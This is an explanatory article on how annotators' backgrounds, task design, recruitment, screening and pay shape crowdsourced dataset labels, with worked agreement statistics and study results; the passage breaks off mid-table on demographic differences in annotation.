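# How annotators' backgrounds shape crowdsourced datasets, and how annotation is documented

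## How does a crowd's judgement become a dataset label?

Data annotation means attaching a label, score or preference to a piece of data so that someone can train or test a machine-learning model on it. The data may be a photograph, a social-media post or a pair of chatbot answers. The people who supply the labels are annotators, and the person or organisation that designs and pays for the task is the requester. Many requesters find annotators by crowdsourcing. They split the work into tasks that take a few seconds or minutes and post them on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone who meets the entry conditions can do them for a small fee.

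Most people will agree on whether a photograph shows a human face, so it hardly matters who labels it. But annotators may disagree about whether a comment is offensive, so a dataset of such labels depends partly on who they were, what the requester asked them and how the requester combined their answers. Researchers have studied this dependence since at least the early 2010s, and some have created forms for dataset makers to record how they ran the annotation.

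### One tweet, five annotators

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of tweets labelled as offensive or not offensive. One example is "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", which the researchers reworded slightly so that nobody could trace the original tweet. Of the five people who labelled it, three answered "not offensive" and two answered "offensive".

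The researchers, who were the requester here, downloaded English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. They ran five automatic classifiers on a random pool of about 400,000 of these tweets. They then picked 11,700 for labelling, with equal numbers on which the classifiers were unanimous, split four to one, and split three to two. As a result, difficult tweets were much more common in the sample than on Twitter.

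Annotators on Mechanical Turk then chose one of two answers to the question "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?" Their instructions were to judge independently of their own opinions, which is slightly at odds with a question about what "you" would find offensive. The definition that followed covered profane, rude, violent or vulgar language, including sarcasm, that someone uses to insult or debase a targeted person or group. Each annotator had to decide alone whether a television network is a "group" and whether the word "metaphorically" makes the sentence non-violent, because the definition settles neither.

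Annotators received the tweets in batches of five, each including one test tweet that three expert linguists had all labelled the same way. The researchers discarded any batch in which the annotator got the test tweet wrong, and all the work of anyone whose accuracy on the test tweets was below 70%. Pay averaged about six dollars an hour, and the researchers paid for finished batches even when they later discarded them. Other requesters are less generous. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a proposal for documenting crowdsourced annotation, cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Workers who risk rejection or lost pay have a reason to give the answer they think the requester wants.

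Repeated labelling, in which several people label the same item, protects against one careless click and is the only way to see disagreement, but every extra label costs money. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot to find a reasonable number of annotators, which collected ten ratings for each of 200 comments and checked how soon the running average came within 10% of the ten-rating average. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five were enough for 78%, which left about a fifth unsettled. The ten-rating average was itself based on only ten people from the same platform. Tasks with more possible answers need more annotators. In *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), where the task had more than a dozen options, the spread of answers became stable only at about 15 annotators per sentence.

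The requester usually combines the five answers into one, a step called aggregation. The most common method is majority vote. The tweet about Fox News got three votes to two for "not offensive", so that becomes its gold label, the single label that users of the dataset treat as correct (also called "ground truth"). Users don't see the two dissenting votes unless the requester publishes them as well. Leonardelli's group released the level of agreement for each tweet to researchers who ask for the data, but left out the annotators' identifiers to prevent profiling. A user can therefore see that a tweet split three to two, but not whether the same two people also dissented on other tweets.

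A model learns to reproduce the gold labels in its training data, and developers then score it against the gold labels in test data, which they hold back during training. Leonardelli and colleagues put 75% of the tweets on each topic into training data and 25% into test data. If the Fox News tweet is in the training data, a model learns to treat similar sentences as harmless. If it is in the test data, a model that flags it is marked wrong, even though two out of five people also flagged it.

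Labelling items from scratch is becoming less common. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describes a shift towards having a model propose the label and a person check it. People tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, so some of their disagreement is never recorded.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same items the same labels. The votes on all 10,753 tweets that ended up with five labels were distributed as follows.

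| Votes (offensive : not offensive) | Majority label | Tweets | Agreeing pairs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 0 | offensive | 866 | 10 |
| 4 : 1 | offensive | 1,113 | 6 |
| 3 : 2 | offensive | 1,389 | 4 |
| 2 : 3 | not offensive | 1,673 | 4 |
| 1 : 4 | not offensive | 2,043 | 6 |
| 0 : 5 | not offensive | 3,669 | 10 |

Raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label, averaged over all the tweets, and here it is 0.71. Five annotators make ten pairs, so when they split three to two, four of the ten pairs agree: three in the majority and one in the minority. A single vote decided the gold label for 3,062 tweets, about 28% of the total.

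Raw agreement flatters the annotators, because people can agree by luck. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives an extreme case. Two annotators look for a rare phenomenon in a text of 19,000 words, each marks 200 words, and they have not one word in common. They still agree on 98% of the text. For this reason researchers report measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. One of the most widely used is Fleiss's kappa:

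κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the raw agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, 34.1% of the individual labels are "offensive" and 65.9% are "not offensive". Two people labelling at random at those rates would both choose "offensive" with probability 0.341² = 0.116 and both choose "not offensive" with probability 0.659² = 0.434. Ae is the sum of these, 0.55, so κ = (0.71 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.36, which means the annotators reached roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

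Computational linguists have tended to accept values above 0.8 as reliable, according to Artstein, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that no threshold is universally accepted. A kappa of 0.36 is poor by that standard, but the sample was deliberately full of difficult tweets. The researchers also estimated the votes for the whole pool of 400,000 tweets, with about 69% unanimous and 12% split three to two. The same calculation on those estimates gives a raw agreement of 0.85 but a kappa of only 0.42. Kappa is only slightly higher because offensive tweets are rarer in the full pool, and two people who nearly always answer "not offensive" will agree most of the time by chance. When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even if annotators almost always agree.

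So a low value is a reason to look further. James lists unclear instructions, insufficient training and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes, and the number alone is not enough to distinguish them. Leonardelli's group read the tweets on which annotators had split three to two and found many that needed missing context, along with rhetorical questions and outbursts of anger with no clear target. They also trained a classifier on 900 of these tweets, once with the majority labels and once with random ones. It scored 0.639 with the majority labels and 0.505 with the random ones on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the offensive tweets without flagging the others. The narrow majorities were therefore not random, but the experiment doesn't explain why the other two annotators disagreed.

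Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that annotators may reach high agreement because they share a prejudice, which makes them consistently wrong. A high overall value can also hide a part of the data on which annotators are guessing. In one project that Artstein describes, four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Agreement, on a measure closely related to kappa, was 0.79 over all the replies but 0.10 for the half of the replies that were evasive.

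### Questions with and without a checkable answer

Low agreement means different things on different tasks. If the task is to mark the parts of speech in a sentence, disagreement probably comes from unclear guidelines, and the annotators can resolve it by discussion. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "subjective" for tasks that have several plausible labels and no single valid one. Its standard example is offensiveness. In the main study by Kumar and colleagues, annotators disagreed in some way on 85% of 107,620 comments, although the researchers had oversampled the kind of comment people disagree about.

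Khurana and colleagues argue that better information would remove some disagreement even on a subjective task. They trace disagreement to three sources: a vague task, an ambiguous item and the annotators themselves. A post containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed is ambiguous, since a reader needs to know who wrote it. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people can still disagree about whether older people can be targets of hate speech. More context would help with only the first disagreement, but majority vote treats both the same way.

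Aroyo and Welty found that tasks do not divide neatly into subjective and checkable ones. In a task that appears factual, their annotators read sentences from medical texts and marked which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", each sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence reported that a physician had been the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as stating that haemophilia causes the arthropathy. They knew this to be true and read it into the sentence, which does not state it. Crowd annotators without medical training took the sentence more literally and marked no relation.

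Aroyo and Welty conclude more broadly that experts gave no better annotations than the crowd, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average accuracy over twelve relations was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts. The experts did better on seven of the twelve, and their average was lower mainly because of one relation, "associated with", where they scored 0.31 and the crowd scored 0.87. The haemophilia case, which does not depend on these averages, shows that annotators' prior knowledge can change their labels even when the text answers the question.

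More broadly, they reject what they call the "one truth" myth, the assumption behind most data collection that every item has one correct interpretation. They even claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but their own practice is more moderate. They score annotators for accuracy, which requires an answer key, and they label as low quality any worker who persistently disagrees with everyone else. Their examples support the narrower claim that many items have more than one reasonable reading and that a single gold label hides which items those are.

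### Are annotators interchangeable?

The kappa calculation above does not depend on who cast which vote. Fleiss's kappa pools everyone's labels, on the reasoning that a reliable procedure should give the same result whoever carries it out. According to Artstein, Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the related measure alpha, insisted that annotators be interchangeable and that the written manual contain everything they need to know. A good argument for this is that if another group with the same manual would produce different labels, a user of the dataset cannot tell whether the labels describe the items or the group.

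Díaz and colleagues trace the assumption that workers are interchangeable to piecework, the factory system of paying per finished item. Piecework produced the "unskilled worker" as a replaceable component, and crowdwork platforms present their workers in much the same way. Requesters usually choose workers by their record. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, admitted US residents whose earlier requesters had approved at least 95% of their work. Munir and colleagues found that requesters in the literature they reviewed also judged suitability by past accuracy, speed and low disagreement. Such a record makes a worker who often disagrees with others for good reasons look like a bad worker.

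Díaz and colleagues argue instead that social position, identity and experience shape how annotators apply what they know. The standpoint that a person's identity and experience give them is called positionality. Researchers also speak of the positionality of a dataset or a model, meaning the groups whose judgements it matches best. Professional background is a simple example. In a study that Artstein recounts, people read phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" in medical records and estimated how likely the writer thought the illness was. Those with medical training gave higher estimates than those without. The trained readers were probably closer to the truth, since doctors had written the records for other doctors, whereas in the haemophilia example medical knowledge misled people. Which annotators are right for a task therefore depends on what the requester wants to know.

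One response, perspectivism, is to keep each annotator's label and build models that predict individual answers or the spread of answers instead of one "correct" label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) gives two reasons: annotators often disagree in ways worth recording, and a combined label can misrepresent a population even when the requester has recruited a diverse crowd. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a weak form, which takes several perspectives into account only during annotation, from a strong form, whose supporters also expect the finished model to express them. Neither form requires disagreement to follow demographic lines. A perspectivist dataset would give the Fox News tweet five rows, one for each annotator. Whether age, politics or anything else about those five people explained the split would be a separate question.

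## Which decisions made before labelling begins determine whose views are recorded?

Before labelling begins, the requester chooses the possible answers, writes the instructions and sets the conditions for taking part. Any of these choices can keep a view out of the dataset. For example, someone who finds the Fox News tweet offensive might fail an entry requirement, or might take part but not label it offensive because they decide the written definition covers only attacks on people.

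### Categories and definitions

Annotators can record only the judgements that the categories allow. When Davidson and colleagues built a dataset of labelled tweets in 2017, they treated hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive, so anyone who thought a tweet was both had to pick one. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) considered this too restrictive, and when they relabelled 3,000 of the tweets for *Annotation Sensitivity*, they let annotators choose both.

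*The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case in which the rating questions missed something an annotator knew. Ahmed's team sat with six annotators in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, as they rated more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict for toxicity on a scale from one to ten. The rating software asked literal questions, such as whether a post explicitly threatened bodily harm or attacked a named group for its race or religion. One post claimed that hijab and peace are hard to combine and that people should choose one and ban the other. By the software's criteria, it looked like a political complaint that would score a two or a three. One young woman recognised it as the kind of sentence that has come before violence, but she had no way to record this.

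Ahmed concludes that the software imposed a secular, Western view on communities for whom religion is the basis of right and wrong. The episode is a single observation and supports a more limited conclusion, that the requester had left out any way to record a threat that only some readers recognise. The post plainly targets Muslims, so annotators could also have flagged it under a secular scheme with a category for implied threats.

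Two datasets that use the same name for a category can end up with different labels if they define it differently. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people in the US to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, they randomly gave each person one of six definitions (three concepts, each in a short and a long version), and they used all the definitions on the same 300 articles. The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that shifts responsibility and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The definition's length made little difference, and the choice of concept mattered much less for political bias, where the largest gap was 0.19.

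In the same experiment, the effects of annotators' political orientation and attitudes to gender stayed within 0.10 of a point. This suggests that the definition matters more than the annotator, though the difference may be smaller than it looks. If the limit applies to each one-step move on the eight-step political scale, as it would in a standard model of this kind, people at opposite ends could still differ by as much as 0.7 of a point. The definitions also moved the average rating, but people given the same definition still disagreed a great deal about individual articles. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure related to kappa, was 0.39 overall and only 0.17 for linguistic bias.

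### Inviting opinions or imposing one set of rules

Requesters also use the instructions to tell annotators whether they want their opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that requesters should decide this in advance. In what they call descriptive annotation, annotators judge by their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, annotators set their own beliefs aside and apply a single belief the requester has written into the guidelines.

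The researchers compared the two on 200 tweets over which earlier annotators had split two to one. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled every tweet as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Supporting text | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
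| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | same as the prescriptive group | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group shows that the guidelines, rather than the question, raised agreement. Its members agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. A requester who supplies only a short definition will therefore probably get personal opinions, whatever they ask for. The kappa of 0.78 shows that detailed guidelines can get 20 strangers to apply the same rules, but it doesn't measure whether those rules are good.

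Prescriptive annotation suits a requester who needs a model to behave in one specified way. A social media company, for example, wants its moderation model to follow company policy. In 2021 a whistleblower released 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for its moderators. When annotators disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the requester can fix either. The guidelines allow only one belief, but if the requester publishes them, anyone can read it and object.

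Descriptive annotation suits researchers who want to know which posts divide people, to model different beliefs, or to estimate how acceptable a model's output would be to its users. Disagreement between annotators doesn't necessarily mean that something needs fixing. Annotators can give their own views, but the dataset includes only the views of those the requester recruited. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item.

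Many requesters do neither. Röttger and colleagues looked at 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found that only five fitted one approach very well. The instructions for the Fox News tweet also fall in between, because they were unclear about whether annotators should use their own opinions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a prescriptive method in which annotators record the guideline behind each label. Such a record would help to show whether the two people who called that tweet offensive had read the definition differently.

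### Layout and examples

Survey researchers have known for decades that the order and wording of questions change people's answers. Kern and colleagues tested whether the same is true of annotation. They randomly assigned 917 annotators in the US to five versions of one task. The versions used the same tweets and definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and differed only in how the questions were arranged. Each tweet received three labels in each version.

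| Arrangement of the questions | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

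The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common arrangement in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two versions, annotators went through all their tweets twice, and they applied each label less often when it came in the second round, possibly because they were tired. If so, some tweets are recorded as harmless because the annotators were tired. An earlier experiment the researchers describe found a larger effect of order, with 46.6% of tweets labelled hateful when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

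These differences also affected models trained on the labels. Models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for those trained on the other versions.

Examples in the instructions can have a similar influence. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers wrote test items, mostly questions, instead of labelling existing ones. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed a single pattern, and so did about 60% of the items workers wrote. In one dataset, every example question about an event's duration contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

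"How long" is the obvious way to ask about duration, so workers would have used it often even without the examples. The researchers therefore had ten graduate students write questions from the same instructions, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions with examples and 38% of those without. The sample was small, and writing questions leaves more room for imitation than choosing a label does. But labelling instructions usually contain examples too. An annotator who has seen only slurs as examples of hate speech may be slower to apply the label to a politely worded post.

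### Who is recruited

The requester's choice of platform determines who can see the task. For years many academic requesters used Mechanical Turk. Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on the platform, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the work was marketed to single parents, carers and people with disabilities, who needed flexibility. The platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*.

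Figures on its workers are therefore useful mainly for interpreting older datasets. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) cites earlier research in which 54% of the workers were between 21 and 35 and 55% had no bachelor's degree. Among 200 US workers in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), 46% considered themselves Democrats and 28% Republicans.

Some of Mechanical Turk's last labels may not express any worker's view. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same short survey to about 50 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research. Its detection methods flagged 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model, compared with 8% on Prolific. The samples were small and the detection methods are imperfect, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

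Many researchers had already moved to Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that Prolific has 101,954 active workers in the US, 53,504 in the UK and 12,785 in Canada. Requesters who accept the first workers to respond may get an unrepresentative group. In *SCOOTER* (2025), which recruited people on Prolific to judge altered images, most participants were under 40 and South Africans were over-represented. Requesters can correct for this with filters, as Wessel and colleagues did to approximate the US population in age, gender and politics.

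Filters can also narrow the group of annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a study that admitted only people in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language, had attended at least some college and had approval ratings of 95% or more. Some items were remarks about Covid vaccination, which people who had not attended college might well have viewed differently.

Companies that supply training data to AI developers recruit in different ways, and nobody has a full count of their workers. Oxford Economics (2025) surveyed US annotators and found that 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the wider workforce. Scale AI, which sells annotation, commissioned the survey (Combs, 2025). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workers as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced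 degrees.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes a much poorer workforce, based on a survey of 160 US data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The sponsors of both surveys have an interest in the result, but the surveys may also have reached different parts of the workforce, since some projects hire specialists and others hire anyone who can follow instructions.

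Data workers surveyed in Europe and Egypt were mostly young. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* reports a median age of 27 in a 2023–24 survey of nine European countries, and participants tended to be highly educated. Raymond (2026) found that 74% of data workers surveyed in Egypt were between 18 and 34 and that 76% were men. According to Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, many labellers in Kenya work for outsourcing firms such as Sama, which has had contracts with Meta and OpenAI. Older people are probably under-represented in much of this work, and so are people without degrees in the US and Europe. How much this changes the labels depends on whether these groups would answer differently.

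Requesters can also recruit people with personal experience of the subject. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 people on Prolific to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. Half had direct experience of the topic, for instance as migrants. This half found the posts more relevant to themselves than the other half did, but did not rate the posts as significantly more harmful. With 52 people in each half, the study could have missed a small difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that recruiting people from an affected group will by itself change the labels.

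### Screening

Requesters screen annotators mainly to keep out people who click without reading. They usually use test questions with fixed answers, like the tweets on which Leonardelli's three linguists agreed. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the researchers took test questions from items with very high agreement. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), workers on the platform Figure Eight answered ten test items at the start, and one in every ten items after that was also a test. Of the 711 people who began, 555 passed and contributed labels.

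Screening annotators with test questions works well if each question has one right answer. On a subjective task, it also removes careful readers who disagree with the requester. Suppose an annotator thinks that mocking a politician is never offensive, and the requester disagrees. If four out of ten test tweets mock politicians, the annotator scores 60% even with the other six right. A 70% rule like the one Leonardelli's group used would discard all of that person's work. A careless worker who picks at random between two answers would still have about a 17% chance of scoring at least 70% and staying in.

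Requesters can reduce the risk of a test removing dissenters by choosing items that nobody could reasonably dispute. But if the people who choose the items share an outlook, they may not notice what others would dispute. No study seems to have measured how many dissenters such tests remove.

Failing a test can affect a worker's access to other tasks, because rejected work lowers the approval rating that many requesters check. Kauffman also describes mass rejections of finished work on Mechanical Turk, which would have lowered the ratings of both careful and careless workers.

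Some checks test attention without testing opinion. Wessel and colleagues checked whether people understood the general idea of bias, gave those who failed a second try, and rejected those who finished too quickly. Researchers can also show the same person an item twice, since a dissenter should give the same unusual answer both times, but careful people also change their answers.

### Training and practice

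Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, measured how much practice changes the way people label. They trained 25 people to mark techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. The annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again without seeing their earlier answers.

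On average, only 65% of the original labels for a technique remained. The total number of labels hardly changed, but annotators used "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more often, which suggests they had replaced a general impression with a more specific term from the guidelines. They had also become faster and more certain of their answers.

The researchers interpret these changes as growing competence, especially among the psychologists and communication experts. As evidence, they gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues to imitate and tested it on the dialogues from the middle two weeks. It scored 0.536 with labels from the second round and 0.521 with labels from the first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the same 25 people supplied the test labels, so the score partly measures how consistent they were with themselves. Agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319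 to 0.327, which could easily be chance. The annotators may have become better at recognising influence, or just more used to the requester's vocabulary. In either case, the same person can label differently in the first week and the fourth, and users of a dataset can't detect this unless it records when each label was made.

Training can also draw out annotators' own views. Munir and colleagues had 60 of their 104 annotators read about a public dispute and talk to a chatbot about their own experience for about five turns. The chatbot turned the conversation into a short first-person account, which annotators could consult as they rated posts. These annotators chose "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for those who went straight to rating, and they rated 25 of the 30 posts as more harmful on average. Agreement was already close to zero because the researchers had chosen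 posts likely to divide people, and it fell further, from 0.111 to 0.066.

A sceptic could say that annotators might take a conversation about identity as a hint that the requester wants them to find harm. The researchers reply that such a hint would have pushed everyone towards the same answer and raised agreement. But it could also lower agreement. Without the conversation, "clearly harmful" was the least popular end of the scale, so moving only some people towards it would spread the ratings more evenly. The experiment shows that a few minutes of preparation can change labels, but not whether the new labels are closer to what people really think.

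### Pay, pressure and imposed meanings

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) argue in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* that biased labels have causes beyond the annotators, on whom most research has focused. They spent several weeks observing work at two companies that annotate images for clients. In their account, clients choose the categories to suit their own products and priorities, managers pass them down, and almost everyone treats them as a technical matter. When an image doesn't fit the categories, annotators try to guess what the client wants. The label may then reflect the annotator's guess at the client's opinion, which the client may never have stated.

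Guessing is harder when workers know little about the project. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a worker at Mercor, a US company that says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. She wrote model answers for a chatbot and detailed criteria for judging them. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for, so she had to define a good answer without knowing who would use it.

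Pay and insecurity give workers a reason to guess instead of objecting. Ahmed writes that most of the annotators in Bangladesh were students from low-income families, and that a recruiter walked between their desks while they worked. The annotators all understood that they could lose the job if they hesitated. Three quarters of the workers in Raymond's survey depended on platforms to pay their bills. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those who had a target time said it was often too short for accurate work. A worker in a hurry has little chance to explain why an item doesn't fit the categories, even if the form has a space for comments.

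The experiments on instructions support part of Miceli and colleagues' argument. Röttger's detailed guidelines brought people with different opinions close to a single answer, and Wessel's definitions changed the ratings of the same articles. In both cases the person who wrote the instructions shaped the labels, which a study of annotators' backgrounds alone would have missed. The evidence on pay and fear is weaker, because it comes from observation and workers' own reports, and none of these studies compares the labels of secure and insecure workers on the same items. Insecure workers may plausibly suppress more of their own judgement, but the size of the effect is unknown.

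The argument also fits some kinds of work better than others. An employee with a manager and a demanding client has more reason to guess than an anonymous Prolific annotator whom the requester has asked for a personal opinion. Instructions also often leave annotators much freedom. Röttger's control group had a definition and still disagreed as much as people giving their own views. In Wessel's experiment, two people rating the same article under the same definition differed by an average of 1.36 points on the six-point scale. Some of that gap is probably due to carelessness or chance, but some may come from the annotators' backgrounds.

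## Do people of different backgrounds label the same item differently?

Researchers test this by giving the same items to people from different groups and comparing their answers. Most studies find some differences, but these are usually modest and vary with the content. In one US study, for example, conservatives found posts hostile to Black people less offensive than liberals did, but found swearing more offensive.

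### Attitudes

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran that study with 641 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Everyone rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but insulted no group. Annotators rated how offensive each post seemed to them and how offensive it could seem to anyone, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Annotators also rated how racist each post was.

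Afterwards the annotators answered questions about seven attitudes. The researchers measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, a set of five statements such as the claim that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the US. The table shows how some of these attitudes, and the annotators' politics, gender and race, related to their ratings of the five anti-Black posts.

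| Annotator's attitude or group | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | r = −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 |
| Traditionalism | r = −0.21 | r = −0.24 |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
| Black compared with white | d = 0.30 | not significant |

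The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. An r of −0.51 means that people whose racist beliefs were one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) above average tended to rate the posts about half a standard deviation less offensive than average. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white annotators 3.59, so d is 0.30. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a Black annotator picked at random would give a higher rating than a white one about 58% of the time.

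The figures 0.51 and 0.30 are on different scales, so they look closer than they are. Expressed as a correlation, the difference between Black and white annotators is only about 0.10 in this sample, where 13% of annotators were Black, and would be about 0.15 if the two groups were the same size. Racist beliefs therefore predicted the ratings much better than race did.

This may be partly because the scale and the posts express similar opinions. One post plays down anti-Black racism, and another complains of getting no government benefits for being white. People who agree with the statements on the scale may well agree with these posts too, and so be less likely to find them offensive. The correlation might be weaker for posts that contain open abuse. Racist beliefs also correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics, so it is hard to separate the two.

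Attitudes mattered much less for the other ten posts. No attitude correlated significantly with how offensive people found the posts in African American English, though racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with rating those posts as racist. The researchers had expected white annotators to judge the dialect more harshly than Black annotators, but found no significant difference. Swearing bothered traditionalists (r = 0.25) and conservatives (r = 0.17) more, while race and gender made no significant difference.

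In the second study, which was closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people labeled 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators labeled each post. Each attitude was measured with a single question. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the coefficient was only −0.13. Race, gender and politics had no significant effect on the ratings of these posts.

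The change of design would have shrunk the effect even if people's views had been the same. In the first study, the researchers averaged each person's ratings of five posts, which cancels out much of the randomness in single ratings. In the second, they analysed each rating separately. If a person's ratings of any two anti-Black posts correlate at 0.4, a correlation of 0.51 with the five-post average corresponds to only 0.37 with a single rating. One question also measures a belief less accurately than five do, which weakens the relationship further. The −0.13 is a regression coefficient, the change in a rating as the belief score rises, so it is not directly comparable with a correlation. The second study also had far fewer people, which makes it easier to miss a real difference between groups.

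The effects did not shrink for posts in African American English, which conservatives in the second study rated as both more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). The second study allowed these posts to contain swearwords and reclaimed slurs, which the first had excluded. For posts containing one such slur, the coefficient for conservatism rose to 0.47 for racism ratings. The annotators' race again made no difference to how they judged the dialect.

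A more recent study of politics and annotation found mostly small effects. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 people on Mechanical Turk label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election for conspiracy theories, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The researchers measured associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1. The largest was 0.27, between political ideology and labelling posts as speculation, and most of the others they describe were between 0.06 and 0.17. Party affiliation made no notable difference to whether annotators labelled posts as satire.

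Even these small associations are uncertain. The statistical tests treat about 3,000 judgements as independent, but only 34 people made them, and only three were Republicans. One or two people with unusual habits could produce an apparent political pattern. Annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to label a post as hate speech, which seems to contradict Sap's results. But the study's definition of hate speech included false statements that damage a person's reputation, so some annotators may have been reacting to attacks on politicians they supported.

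### Race, gender and age

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, compared how demographic groups annotated the same items. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people on Prolific, chosen to match the US population in sex, age and race. Each annotator did one of four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments were, rating how polite work emails were, answering reading questions by highlighting the answer in a passage, or rewriting emails to make them more polite. The table gives differences in the average rating or score, after adjusting for the other characteristics. Pei and Jurgens used Asian annotators as the reference group for race, so the gap between Black and white annotators here is the difference between the published figures for those two groups.

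| Comparison | Offensiveness (1–5) | Politeness (1–5) | Reading score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black, compared with white | +0.29 | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 | +0.03 (not significant) |
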